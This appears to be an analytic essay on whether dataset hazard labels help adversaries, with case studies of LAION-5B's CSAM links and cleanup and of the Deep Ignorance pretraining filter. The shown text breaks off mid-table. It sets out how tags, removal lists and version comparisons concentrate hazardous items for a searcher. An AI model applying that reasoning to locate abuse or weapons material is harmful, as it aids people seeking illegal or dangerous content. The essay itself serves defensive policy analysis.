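# Dataset transparency and the risk of publishing hazard labels for open models

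## What dataset documentation contains, and how a hazard label can be misused

Dataset documentation is published information about a dataset's sources, contents, processing, known limits and permitted uses. Machine-learning researchers write it because a model learns from its data, and modern datasets are far too large to read through. Most of it is harmless, but some of it marks which items relate to a dangerous capability or illegal content. These marks help people who want to keep those items out of a model, and also people who want the items. Hazard metadata here means all information of this kind. A risk tag is hazard metadata attached to a single item or dataset, such as a probability that it is unsafe.

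How much a tag helps an outsider depends on what else the developer has published. A language model consists of numerical parameters, or weights, which a computer sets while processing the training text. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data may stay secret. For an open-data model, the developer also publishes the training data or an exact recipe for assembling it. People loosely call both kinds of model "open", but an outsider can use a list of flagged item numbers to find the documents only if the training data is public.

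### What the documents record

The best-known form of dataset documentation is the datasheet, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset is a set of questions that the dataset's makers answer in prose. The questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the process because they wanted makers to think about the answers before collecting any data.

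Several of the questions already concern hazards. Makers should describe confidential data, sensitive data about people, and anything that a viewer might find offensive or threatening. None of the questions covers material that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. The closest is in the distribution section, where makers report whether export controls or other regulatory restrictions apply to the dataset or to individual instances. A specific and honest answer would be a risk tag. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that datasheets already contain some security-relevant information, and proposes adding only a few questions.

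Datasheets are long, and many of the people who make decisions about a dataset will not read one. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed a shorter, structured summary. They worked for 24 months with 12 teams at a large technology company. The teams produced 22 cards, and the researchers turned the recurring questions into a template covering 31 aspects of a dataset. The 30 experts they asked at the company could give many examples of bad documentation but none of exemplary documentation. Two observations in the paper bear on hazard labels. Readers wanted to know whether missing information was unknown or deliberately withheld; in effect, they wanted notices of exclusion. Pushkarna and colleagues also warn that, although third parties should be able to evaluate the documentation, excessive transparency can leave an AI system vulnerable to adversarial actors.

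Software cannot reliably read either kind of document because both are written in ordinary prose. In *Croissant*, Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a standard four-layer file that accompanies a dataset. One layer gives the dataset's name, licence and version, another lists its files, a third describes how records and fields are arranged in those files, and the last gives the meaning of the fields, for instance which one holds a label and which records are for training. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) added a vocabulary of 20 further fields covering topics such as collection, annotation, personal information and maintenance. Four of these serve what they call AI safety and fairness evaluation: social impact, biases, limitations and use cases. All four take free text, so a dataset's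 maker can describe a hazard there, but the vocabulary has no field specifically for hazards.

The format allows much finer detail. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, the consortium that maintains the standard, provides for labels on single records, provenance down to a single value, and conditions of use that a program can check. Jain and colleagues note that dataset makers typically gather safety information item by item and then aggregate it into a scorecard for the whole dataset. One of their examples is DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that 104 raters judged for harmful content, among other things. Item-level hazard metadata therefore often exists before anyone decides whether to publish it.

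Croissant has spread quickly. Three large repositories described over 400,000 datasets in the format in 2024, and by February 2026 MLCommons (2026) counted 700,000. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, now requires the responsible-AI fields for dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets Track. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that reviewers would see a flag on any submission without them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that registries reject any training dataset that lacks a datasheet.

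Machine-readable hazard metadata could make hazardous datasets easier to find. MLCommons expects AI agents to search an index of Croissant descriptions on a user's behalf. An index that can return every dataset with a given licence could also return every dataset with a given risk tier, if publishers recorded tiers in it. Someone would at least have to find and read the same warning if it were written in a paragraph of prose.

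### Audit, reproduction and correction

Outsiders use documentation to audit, reproduce and correct a dataset. A hazard label contributes differently to each of these uses.

Documentation alone cannot show an auditor whether a dataset contains what its makers claim, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is no proof of a dataset's composition. Croissant adds checksums, short codes computed from a file that change when the file changes. A matching checksum shows that the auditor has the file the maker described, but not that the description is true. The validator that NeurIPS offers to authors tests only that a Croissant file is complete and correctly formatted, so a file can pass with wrong entries. Jain and colleagues' own sample description of ROOTS, the text corpus behind the BLOOM language model, appears to contain a wrong entry. Under biases, it mentions safety ratings for "each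 conversation", which fits the DICES dataset but makes little sense for a corpus of web pages and books. To check a claim such as "the dangerous documents are gone", an auditor has to look at the documents themselves, preferably the ones the makers removed.

Reproduction means that a second team rebuilds the dataset, or a model from it. Gebru and colleagues hoped that researchers could reconstruct a dataset from its datasheet even without access to the original. This works tolerably for a simple collection, but less well when a pretraining data filter, meaning a keyword list or classifier, has removed chosen documents before training. Jain and colleagues describe one such filter in their ROOTS example, which dropped documents with too high a share of flagged words, but they print neither the words nor the cut-off. Another team could build a similar filter from that description but could not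 tell how the two differed. An exact rebuild requires the filter itself or the list of what it removed.

Later users of a dataset find errors and correct their copies. The maintenance questions in a datasheet cover this work, including whether there is an erratum, how users learn of deletions, whether outsiders can contribute, and how those contributions are checked. Somebody who downloaded a dataset last year and wants to delete a harmful item from that copy must be able to identify the item, and knowing its general category isn't enough to do that.

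All three uses therefore favour disclosure about individual items, which is also the most useful kind for someone looking for hazardous items. Aggregate figures, such as the number of items a filter flagged, are enough for a reader deciding whether to use the dataset, but they are much less useful to someone auditing it, rebuilding it or keeping an old copy.

### The forms of hazard metadata

Publishers have several ways of marking hazard, and these give away quite different amounts.

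| Form | What a reader learns | What a searcher still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Label on an item | Which items the labeller judged hazardous | The items themselves, and any order among them |
| Score on an item | A ranking, from which readers can choose their own cut-off | The items themselves |
| Keyword list or classifier | A method of finding similar items, in this dataset or another | The items, and the computing time to run the method |
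| Removal list | Which items the maintainers took out | An older copy, or the original source |
| Exclusion notice | A category of material that the developer left out | The identity of any item |
| Risk tier | How dangerous the labeller considers an item or a whole dataset | If the tier covers a whole dataset, which part of it matters |

A keyword list or classifier is the only one of these that can be reused on other datasets, including ones whose developers never considered hazards. Labels and scores apply only to the dataset they were made for. Reuse could help someone find hazardous material in another dataset, but it also lets other developers clean their own data without building a filter from scratch.

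A maintainer can publish a removal list by accident. If the old version of a dataset stays online next to the cleaned one, anybody can compare the two and see which records were removed. Gebru and colleagues' question about whether older versions will remain available therefore concerns security as well as routine maintenance. A checksum for a large file reveals far less, because it shows that something in the file changed but not which record.

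An exclusion notice reveals which kind of material the developer considered too dangerous to include and, for an open-weight model, which kind of data the model lacks, but it doesn't identify any individual item. Whether the developer's opinion can do harm by itself is a question from the literature on information hazards.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes these hazards by how the information is transferred. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which is all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially potent ideas or data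 that are already "known".

A document with dangerous contents is a data hazard. Tagging it creates an attention hazard, because the tag makes a document that was already in the dataset stand out. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anyone who singles out the potent options shortens it. Secrecy can also draw attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. By that reasoning, even an exclusion notice carries some hazard. Bostrom's typology makes it plausible that a hazard label could help an adversary, but he expressly left aside how common or serious such harms are.

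*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites two historical episodes in which public concern about a weapon seems to have made it more attractive. Japan inferred from the repudiation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that Western powers thought them useful, and Al-Qaeda began its own programme because of American worry about bioterrorism. The paper takes both accounts from other authors and does not examine the evidence for them. Both episodes also concern the choice of a whole class of weapon, which is much less specific than a tag on one document among millions.

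Lewis and colleagues mainly argue that biological information does not divide neatly into safe findings to publish and dangerous ones to withhold. Knowledge of how a common drug works might help someone get round it, while an alarming finding can be useful because it prompts people to prepare defences. Much knowledge is incremental and builds on what is already public. The degree of hazard also depends partly on the reader, since the same information may be dangerous in the hands of a rogue state and useless to a lone terrorist who lacks the money, equipment or skill to apply it. They conclude that there are no "bright lines", only a penumbra of information with an intermediate degree of hazard. To apply a yes-or-no label, someone has to draw a line through that penumbra. With a score, the same problem arises when somebody picks a cut-off.

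One of their cases shows how withholding information can do harm. In 2013, researchers reported what looked like a new type of a known toxin, one that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they published without the genetic sequence, and the journal explained why. The decision was well meant, but it severely restricted the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the sequence was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Secrecy had delayed the outside checks that showed the alarm was overstated.

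### The arithmetic of a search

Bostrom's search task lends itself to a rough calculation. Take a dataset of N items, of which H are hazardous. Someone who reads all of it reads N items and makes H finds, or N/H items per find. Now suppose the publisher tags F items, and the tagged set includes a share r of the hazardous ones. Someone who reads only the tagged items reads F of them and makes rH finds, or F/(rH) items per find. The ratio between the two figures is the enrichment, the number of times denser the hazardous items are in the tagged set than in the whole:

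enrichment = (N/H) ÷ (F/(rH)) = rN/F

Suppose a dataset has N = 1,000,000 items, of which H = 100 are hazardous, and F = 10,000 items are tagged, including a fraction r = 0.9 of the hazardous ones. Without the tags, a searcher reads an average of 10,000 items to find each hazardous one. With them, the searcher reads 10,000/90, or about 111, so the enrichment is 90. Tags scattered at random over 1% of the dataset would catch about 1% of the hazardous items, and the enrichment would be 1.

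H drops out of the formula, so a publisher can put a ceiling on the enrichment without knowing how many hazardous items a dataset holds. Because r cannot exceed 1, the enrichment cannot exceed N/F, which is 100 in the example. Estimating r is harder. It requires a sample in which someone has found the hazardous items independently of the tags, and a decision about what counts as hazardous, for which there are no bright lines.

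The example also shows that a broad filter is a poor guide to hazardous items, since 9,910 of the 10,000 items it tags are harmless. Developers who want a clean training set may well accept that, because losing a harmless document matters little to them and missing a hazardous one may matter a lot. But if a reviewer then checks the tagged items by hand and publishes a removal list of only the 90 that are truly hazardous, every item the searcher reads is a find, and the enrichment rises to 10,000. The list's accuracy makes it useful both for correcting old copies and for searching.

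The formula does not account for the searcher's intentions. The tags cut the readings needed from 10,000 to 111 both for an auditor who wants to examine hazardous items and for a person who wants to misuse them. Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing in the way that gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. Enrichment cannot measure that advantage because it shows only how much the tags help anyone who would otherwise read at random.

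### Two limits on the harm

Few searchers read at random. They have search engines, their own keyword lists and free classifiers, and could produce tags of some kind themselves. Published tags therefore save a searcher at most the effort of producing equivalent ones, called the replication effort. If U is the effort of searching without tags, T the effort with them, and C the replication effort, the saving is the smaller of U − T and C.

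In another invented example, a searcher who spends ten seconds on each item gets through the 10,000 tagged items in about 28 hours and makes 90 finds. Making the same 90 finds in the untagged dataset takes 2,500 hours. The tags save about 2,470 hours if the searcher has no other way to produce them, but only 20 hours if the searcher could have reproduced them in 20 hours with a free classifier.

Lewis and colleagues make the same point without figures. To pose a high risk, they say, information must add significantly to the capacity for harm that is already widely available. They also show why the effort needed to replicate information depends on the adversary. A few highly sophisticated adversaries probably know an easily discovered fact already, or will rediscover it, so publishing it changes little. But when there are many unsophisticated adversaries, many of them would not manage even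 an easy step alone. The effort can also fall over time. A tag that needed expert labour when it appeared may later need only an afternoon of computing, and publishing it then gives away less.

This limit does not apply to attention hazards. The effort of replicating a result matters only for someone who is already searching, but a hazard label may also affect someone who never thought the dataset held anything of interest. It gives that person the idea of looking as well as the result.

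The other limit is that finding material is only one step towards using it. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which a piece matters less when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece matters most. In biology that piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists seldom write down and that no dataset contains. An enrichment of 90 in one step might then make very little difference to the whole project. This limit is weaker where possession is itself the offence, as with the child abuse images that some links in the LAION-5B image dataset led to, because finding the material is then nearly the only step.

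### What to ask of a hazard label

It follows that the danger of a label cannot be read off the label. Three questions do most of the work of estimating it.

A developer about to train a model on the dataset needs item-level tags or a cleaned copy, but a reader comparing datasets can manage with totals. If the people with a good use for the tags are few and identifiable, the publisher can use managed access, which means releasing the tags only to approved users, under conditions and usually with a record of use. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who obtains sensitive information as one option between openness and secrecy. If thousands of anonymous users hold copies that need correcting, managed access won't reach most of them.

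*What does the tag add to what people can already find?* Answering this requires comparing enrichment with replication cost separately for each kind of adversary that seems likely. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who compare publishing AI research with disclosing software flaws, also consider what an attacker could have learned anyway.

The risk from a hazard label depends partly on whether anyone can still restrict the material itself. If the host has deleted a labelled document and no copies survive, the label leads to nothing. If the document is under managed access, the label helps only people the holder has already approved. Publishing the data usually rules out both kinds of restriction, and publication is often required. NeurIPS, for example, requires the data for accepted dataset papers to be publicly available by the deadline for the final version. Once many people have copies, withholding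 the label may be the only control left, but for people who are already searching, it adds at most the effort of reproducing the label.

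## LAION-5B: safety scores, links to child abuse images, and a cleaned release

LAION, a German non-profit that builds open datasets for machine learning, released LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is a fully public list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption and a computed probability that the image is unsafe. In December 2023, a researcher showed that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Many people already had copies of the dataset, so LAION had to find a way to delete the links without revealing to those people which ones they were.

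### Why LAION published the scores

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected about 50 billion images with written descriptions, then discarded around 90% of them using CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match. LAION published only metadata: each image's link, caption, dimensions and a few computed scores. Anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the websites that host them.

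The unsafe score came from a classifier for pornographic and sexualised images, which flagged about 3% of the dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues tagged those images rather than deleting them, to encourage research on curation and to let each user decide what to include. They tried to remove illegal images before release with an automated filter, but warned that such filters are far from perfect and that nobody should rely on the tags to produce a safe subset for a commercial product. They recommended the dataset for academic research only, and presented it as the first opportunity for outsiders to "audit and refine" a dataset of that size.

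Companies trained commercial models on the dataset anyway, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) write in *Who's in and who's out?* that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two image generators trained on similar data, each had tens of millions of users.

Because LAION published links rather than the images themselves, it was also unclear who should deal with a harmful image. LAION offered a public search tool, partly so that people could find pictures of themselves and ask for their removal. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, when someone found their own medical records in the dataset, a LAION team member replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

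### The audit of 2023

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied harm from online technology, began studying LAION-5B in about September 2023. An outsider had reported what looked like illegal content but could not get anyone to act. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) set out to measure how much child sexual abuse material the dataset linked to.

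In the United States it is a crime to search for or view child abuse images, and most researchers have no exemption, so Thiel worked with hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Child-protection bodies keep lists of hashes of known illegal images, and nobody can turn a hash back into the picture. A cryptographic hash, like the checksums in Croissant, stops matching after any change to the file, but a perceptual hash still matches after small alterations. Thiel's team submitted links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetched the images and compared their perceptual hashes with those of known ones. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse content. They reported matches to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, and the Canadian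 Centre for Child Protection confirmed the matches where it could.

The published scores mattered because PhotoDNA is slow at this scale. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), Thiel recalled a default limit of five queries a second. Checking all 5.85 billion links at that rate would take about 37 years, so his team started with the items that LAION's metadata marked as most likely to be a problem, and used confirmed matches to choose further candidates. Thiel said that LAION's decision to classify unsafe images was "definitely helpful to this research".

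404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported in December 2023 that the audit had found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. Thiel thought these counts were too low because about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, the hash lists covered only known images, and the classifier that guided the search made mistakes. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times higher.

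Nobody outside the company could have done this with a closed dataset. The audit needed the links to submit for matching and the scores to decide which to submit first. An outsider who has only a finished model can test whether it produces abusive images, but cannot infer from them what was in the training data, because a model can also combine concepts learned separately from legal pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and that he could examine this one only because its makers had been open about their training material. As of March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, had found no leading developer that had published even a summary of its training data.

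An offender could in principle have used the scores in the same way. Neither Thiel nor LAION reports whether anyone did, so the audit is the only documented use of the scores to find this material.

### The withdrawal and the argument about blame

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2023) said this was temporary and done out of "an abundance of caution", and that it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, to find illegal links. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it also noted that European law required the immediate deletion of such data.

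When it published a cleaned version eight months later, LAION complained that Stanford had not warned it about the links. According to LAION (2024), it learned of them from a Bloomberg journalist one day before the report, although the Observatory had known for weeks or months. LAION argued that anyone who finds a security problem should tell the maintainer first, so that the maintainer can act before the problem becomes public. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION before the study's release, and said he did not intend the study as "some kind of gotcha".

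The complaint has some merit, because anyone who downloaded the dataset that autumn also got the illegal links, and an early warning might have prevented some of those downloads. But it would not have affected copies downloaded earlier, and LAION's own copies were offline before the report appeared. Thiel had also sent the links to child-protection bodies, which could ask the hosts to remove the images.

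LAION had earlier warnings. In 2021 its lead engineer wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate illegal links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 a user reported a suspicious dataset entry on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models and datasets. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead but he had removed the entry anyway.

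Thiel mainly criticised LAION for relying on its own filter and not consulting a child-safety organisation. He told Hendrix that if LAION had consulted one, it could have excluded every known illegal image while assembling the dataset. The later cleanup supports his claim at least in part, because it used lists of known images that such organisations already kept.

Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, also blamed the NeurIPS conference. Its reviewers raised severe ethical concerns about the LAION-5B paper, but the ethics reviewers recommended acceptance because the authors would distribute the work anyway, and the paper then won an award. Gupta wants developers to run verifiable checks before they release web-scale data, and wants the law to hold them strictly liable if they release it unvetted. A rule about release would fall mainly on open developers,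 though, because a company that trained on the same web pages but published nothing would not be liable under it.

### Removing the links without listing them

Thiel began the project hoping to solve the problem by finding and deleting the illegal links. He gave up on this because platforms such as Hugging Face keep a revision history for datasets. If a maintainer deletes a few thousand links, the history shows which ones. Erasing the history would not have helped much, because people could still have compared the cleaned dataset with old copies to recover the list of removed links, which 404 Media described as a "roadmap".

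By December 2023 Thiel thought that hosts should stop offering the LAION datasets for download, perhaps keeping some copies for research. His group advised people who had built their own training sets from LAION-5B to delete them or have an intermediary clean them (Fortune, 2023). He told Hendrix that if researchers kept using the dataset, somebody would have to change it drastically, for example by removing all explicit images or all images of children.

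LAION's solution partly achieved that. To identify the illegal links, it first obtained hash lists from the child-protection bodies under formal partnerships. The Internet Watch Foundation supplied 2.2 million hashes, the Canadian centre supplied 14 million, and Thiel sent 3,114 from his audit. LAION already had hashes for its own images, computed in early 2023 after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues warned in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that attackers could slip false images into datasets of this kind. LAION only had to compare the two sets of hashes, so nobody opened a link or looked at a picture.

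The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British one 18, and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION gives a total of 2,236, presumably because some images were on more than one list. LAION says the total includes all 1,008 items that outside bodies had validated for Stanford.

LAION overstates its result when it calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says that the figure refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links. The figure may well exceed the number of listed images that were still online, since many of the links were probably dead. But the matching could not find an illegal image that no organisation had listed by July 2024. It would also miss a listed image that somebody had resized or saved again, because LAION compared cryptographic hashes. About 1,400 of the hashes that Thiel supplied matched nothing in LAION's data, and LAION does not explain why. Thiel guessed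 that the whole dataset contained two to five times his own count, including images that nobody had yet identified, and LAION's matching neither confirms nor refutes that guess.

LAION deleted the 2,236 matches along with about 65 million suspicious items, which it selected using its safety score and a set of text filters. It released the result as Re-LAION-5B research on 30 August 2024. A second version, Re-LAION-5B research-safe, also leaves out most of the sexual content, which brings the total removed to 176 million. Anyone with an old copy, or a dataset built from one, can compare it with the new release and delete any items missing from that release. LAION says this comparison is safe to use because the illegal links are hidden among a large number of irrelevant ones.

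### How much the comparison gives away

The enrichment formula from the previous section gives a rough test of that claim. All the known matches are in the removed pool, so the enrichment equals the size of the dataset divided by the size of the pool.

| Set of items | Size | Items per known match | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 5.85 billion | 2.6 million | 1 |
| Items missing from the research-safe version | 176 million | 79,000 | 33 |
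| Items missing from the research version | 65 million | 29,000 | 90 |
| A list of the matches alone, which LAION did not publish | 2,236 | 1 | 2.6 million |

LAION is right that the cleaned release does not identify any particular link to abuse material. The release still reveals some information, but far less than a precise list would have.

The safety tag that LAION had published in 2022 already revealed similar information. It flagged about 3% of the images, so abuse images could be at most about 33 times as concentrated among the flagged images as in the whole dataset. For someone who already had the scored dataset, comparing the versions may have increased that concentration only by a further factor of about three.

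LAION's totals leave some doubt about the size of the pool. The research version contains 5.53 billion items, about 320 million fewer than the original, rather than the 65 million fewer that LAION reports. LAION does not explain the difference. It may have scaled up a count from the English part of the dataset to get the 65 million, since it gives the same percentage for both. If all 320 million are missing from the new version, the enrichment is only about 18, and the comparison is safer than LAION's figures suggest.

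A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes a searcher can't tell the matches from the other items in the pool. LAION partly addresses this by drawing the other items from those that its own score and text filters had marked, so these signals distinguish the matches less well than they would among random items. But LAION reports no test of whether someone with additional information could pick out the matches, and it can't control what information people will have in future. Nor can it stop people from comparing the two versions of the dataset, since both are in circulation.

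Dead links provide further protection. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links no longer worked, by subtracting the 1,008 that Stanford had validated as live in December 2023. The estimate is crude, because Stanford did not claim to have found every live link. It is plausible that many were dead, though, because child-protection bodies work to get the images on their lists taken down, and Thiel had also reported his finds to them. If only 1,008 links still worked, about one in every 64,000 items in the pool would be a live link to such an image. Dead links give no protection where somebody downloaded the images while the links still worked.

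A dataset of this size loses little from padding, the removal of harmless items along with hazardous ones to hide which are which. LAION removed about 1% of its items and considers the effect on research insignificant. About one in 29,000 of the removed items was hazardous. A collection of 10,000 images could not match that ratio, because hiding ten hazardous images would mean removing 290,000 images in total.

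The drawback for auditors is greater. An outsider can see that the pool has been removed but cannot check whether LAION identified the right 2,236 items, because nobody is allowed to see which they are. Only people who already know of a particular item can confirm its removal. Human Rights Watch (2024) did this for another kind of harmful link. It had found personal photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset, some with details that made the children easy to trace. It gave LAION the links and later confirmed that those photographs were missing from the new release. It had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 6,000 items, and expected many more to remain.

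LAION would like hash lists to be shared more widely. It recommends that every laboratory collecting web data obtain them from the child-protection bodies, and suggests that a list mixed with vast numbers of irrelevant hashes could even be public. But a hash list works as a removal list for anyone who holds a dataset with matching hashes, because it identifies the flagged items. The irrelevant hashes would hide those items only if they also matched real items in that dataset. Sharing lists only with approved partners avoids this problem, as does a system that reports matches without revealing the list. Encrypted matching makes the same kind of system possible for DNA sequences.

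### The dataset and its derivatives since 2024

LAION put both new versions behind a gate on Hugging Face, where users had to state their affiliation and consent to research use of material that might disturb them. The gate is weaker than managed access. In May 2026, LAION's page for the English part of the research-safe version listed the dataset as publicly accessible to anyone who logged in, agreed to share contact information and accepted the conditions, with no mention of reviewing applicants. The gate can record who downloads the data, but it is unlikely to stop someone willing to give a false name. It also came too late to control access to the old dataset, which a searcher needs to make the comparison.

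People still use the cleaned release. In April 2026, LAION's page showed about 12,100 monthly downloads of the English research-safe part, and in May it showed 1,781. These figures count downloads rather than people, so they are a poor measure of how many researchers rely on the release. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a captioned dataset built from the cleaned release.

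The comparison has also worked as LAION intended for at least one project that drew on the old dataset. *MONET* (2026) describes a collection of images for training image generators, some of them from the English part of LAION-5B. Its makers kept only the LAION images that also appear in the research-safe release. This removed 1.29 million images without the makers needing to know which of them, if any, were illegal. They then removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three classifiers flagged.

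Other dataset makers now check their images against lists of known abuse material before release. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes using PhotoDNA to check only the images from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, because the dataset's other sources had already gone through similar filters. Hong and colleagues had found that CommonPool's filter for explicit content missed a good deal. About 1% of the items they sampled came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as unsuitable for work. They published that share but offer the list of websites only on request, so a maintainer can remove the items without every reader of the paper getting the list.

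Old copies of LAION-5B still exist. Hugging Face disabled a third party's copy of what appears to be the original, and its notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, refers visitors to the cleaned version. The notice must date from after the cleaned release, so at least one old copy was still on the platform then. Hugging Face can disable the copies it hosts, but no platform can remove those on private disks. A LAION spokesperson told Fortune (2024) that deleting a link from the dataset does not delete the image from the web.

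Cleaning the dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lay in the models, and that people had probably built thousands of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on a broad selection of LAION-5B that included explicit images. When LAION published the cleaned dataset, he commended the improvements and called for the withdrawal of the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway had removed one of them, an older and lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement. A researcher had recently asked Runway why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of research models that it no longer maintained.

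## Deep Ignorance: a filtered text corpus whose removed documents were withheld

LAION could find illegal images because child-protection bodies already kept lists of them. Researchers who want to keep weapons-related text out of a language model also need labelled examples, but a collection of genuine instructions would be dangerous to share. Many of them instead use proxy data, which resembles hazardous knowledge closely enough for research but which its makers judge safe to share. One widely used source is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy).

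In August 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, described a filter they had built from WMDP's biology papers. They had run it on a corpus of about 410 million documents. They published the original corpus and the models they trained, but withheld the documents the filter removed.

### WMDP's public questions and restricted papers

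Li and colleagues released WMDP in March 2024. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which anyone can download. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper about EleutherAI's filter, explains that subject experts designed the questions to test knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

The questions come with a collection of 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, which users have to register to download. Li and colleagues also withheld their own keyword list and did not disclose which paper each question came from. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost them over $200,000.

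It makes sense to restrict the papers more tightly than the questions. Someone who reads every question learns at most 1,273 facts, whereas someone with the papers can train a model on the whole subject, or train a classifier to find more text like them. O'Brien and colleagues did both, using the papers to build their filter and then to try to undo its effect. The papers come from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so a determined reader could have found each one without WMDP. The collection adds the experts' selection, which makes it hazard metadata, like a removal list. That justifies asking who wants it, though registration protects little unless somebody checks the applicants.

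Other test makers keep even the questions private, as Götting and colleagues did with the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. A private test can cover material too sensitive to print, and developers can't train on its questions by accident. Accidental training is a real worry with public tests such as WMDP. When O'Brien and colleagues picked three models to check its questions, they included one whose training data ended before March 2024, in case the others had been trained on the answers.

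On the other hand, publishing a test lets outsiders find its faults, and WMDP had serious ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The three models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer choices. All three got the same 405 questions right without seeing the questions, so O'Brien and colleagues set those aside and reported results on the other 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

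### How the filter works

The filter has two parts, a keyword list and a classifier. To make the list, the researchers used a large language model to pick out technical terms from WMDP's papers, then kept 6,178 that were characteristic of those papers rather than of biology in general. A program then searched every document for these terms. The search needs only ordinary processors, and more than 90% of documents passed without further checks.

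The classifier is a small language model that reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each is to contain proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Almost all the expert-labelled documents were scientific papers, which are unrepresentative of web text, so the researchers added versions of the papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. They also added web documents that a larger language model had labelled.

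Deep Ignorance combined the keyword list and the classifier in several ways. The strong filter uses only the keyword list and removes everything it flags, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main training corpus. Models usually finish training on a smaller, better selection of text, and the strong filter removed 9.36% of that. The weak filter treats the main corpus the same way, but in the final selection it keeps flagged documents that the classifier clears, and it removed 4.96% there.

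Both filters deliberately remove many irrelevant documents, because the researchers considered it worse to miss a relevant document than to lose an irrelevant one. The paper prints some of the documents that the weak filter removed even after the classifier had evaluated them. They include an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a news item about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

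O'Brien and colleagues then trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in their data and in any safeguards added afterwards, so a gap between the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model is good evidence of what the filter did. Few groups outside the large companies can afford this kind of experiment, since the computing contract for the training runs came to $476,000. Several companies had mentioned filtering their own training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

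### What the filter did to the models

The card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the baseline, lists scores for the whole set of models. Random guessing would score about 25% in the first two columns.

| Model | Proxy questions, multiple choice | Proxy questions, answers rated separately | MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
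| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
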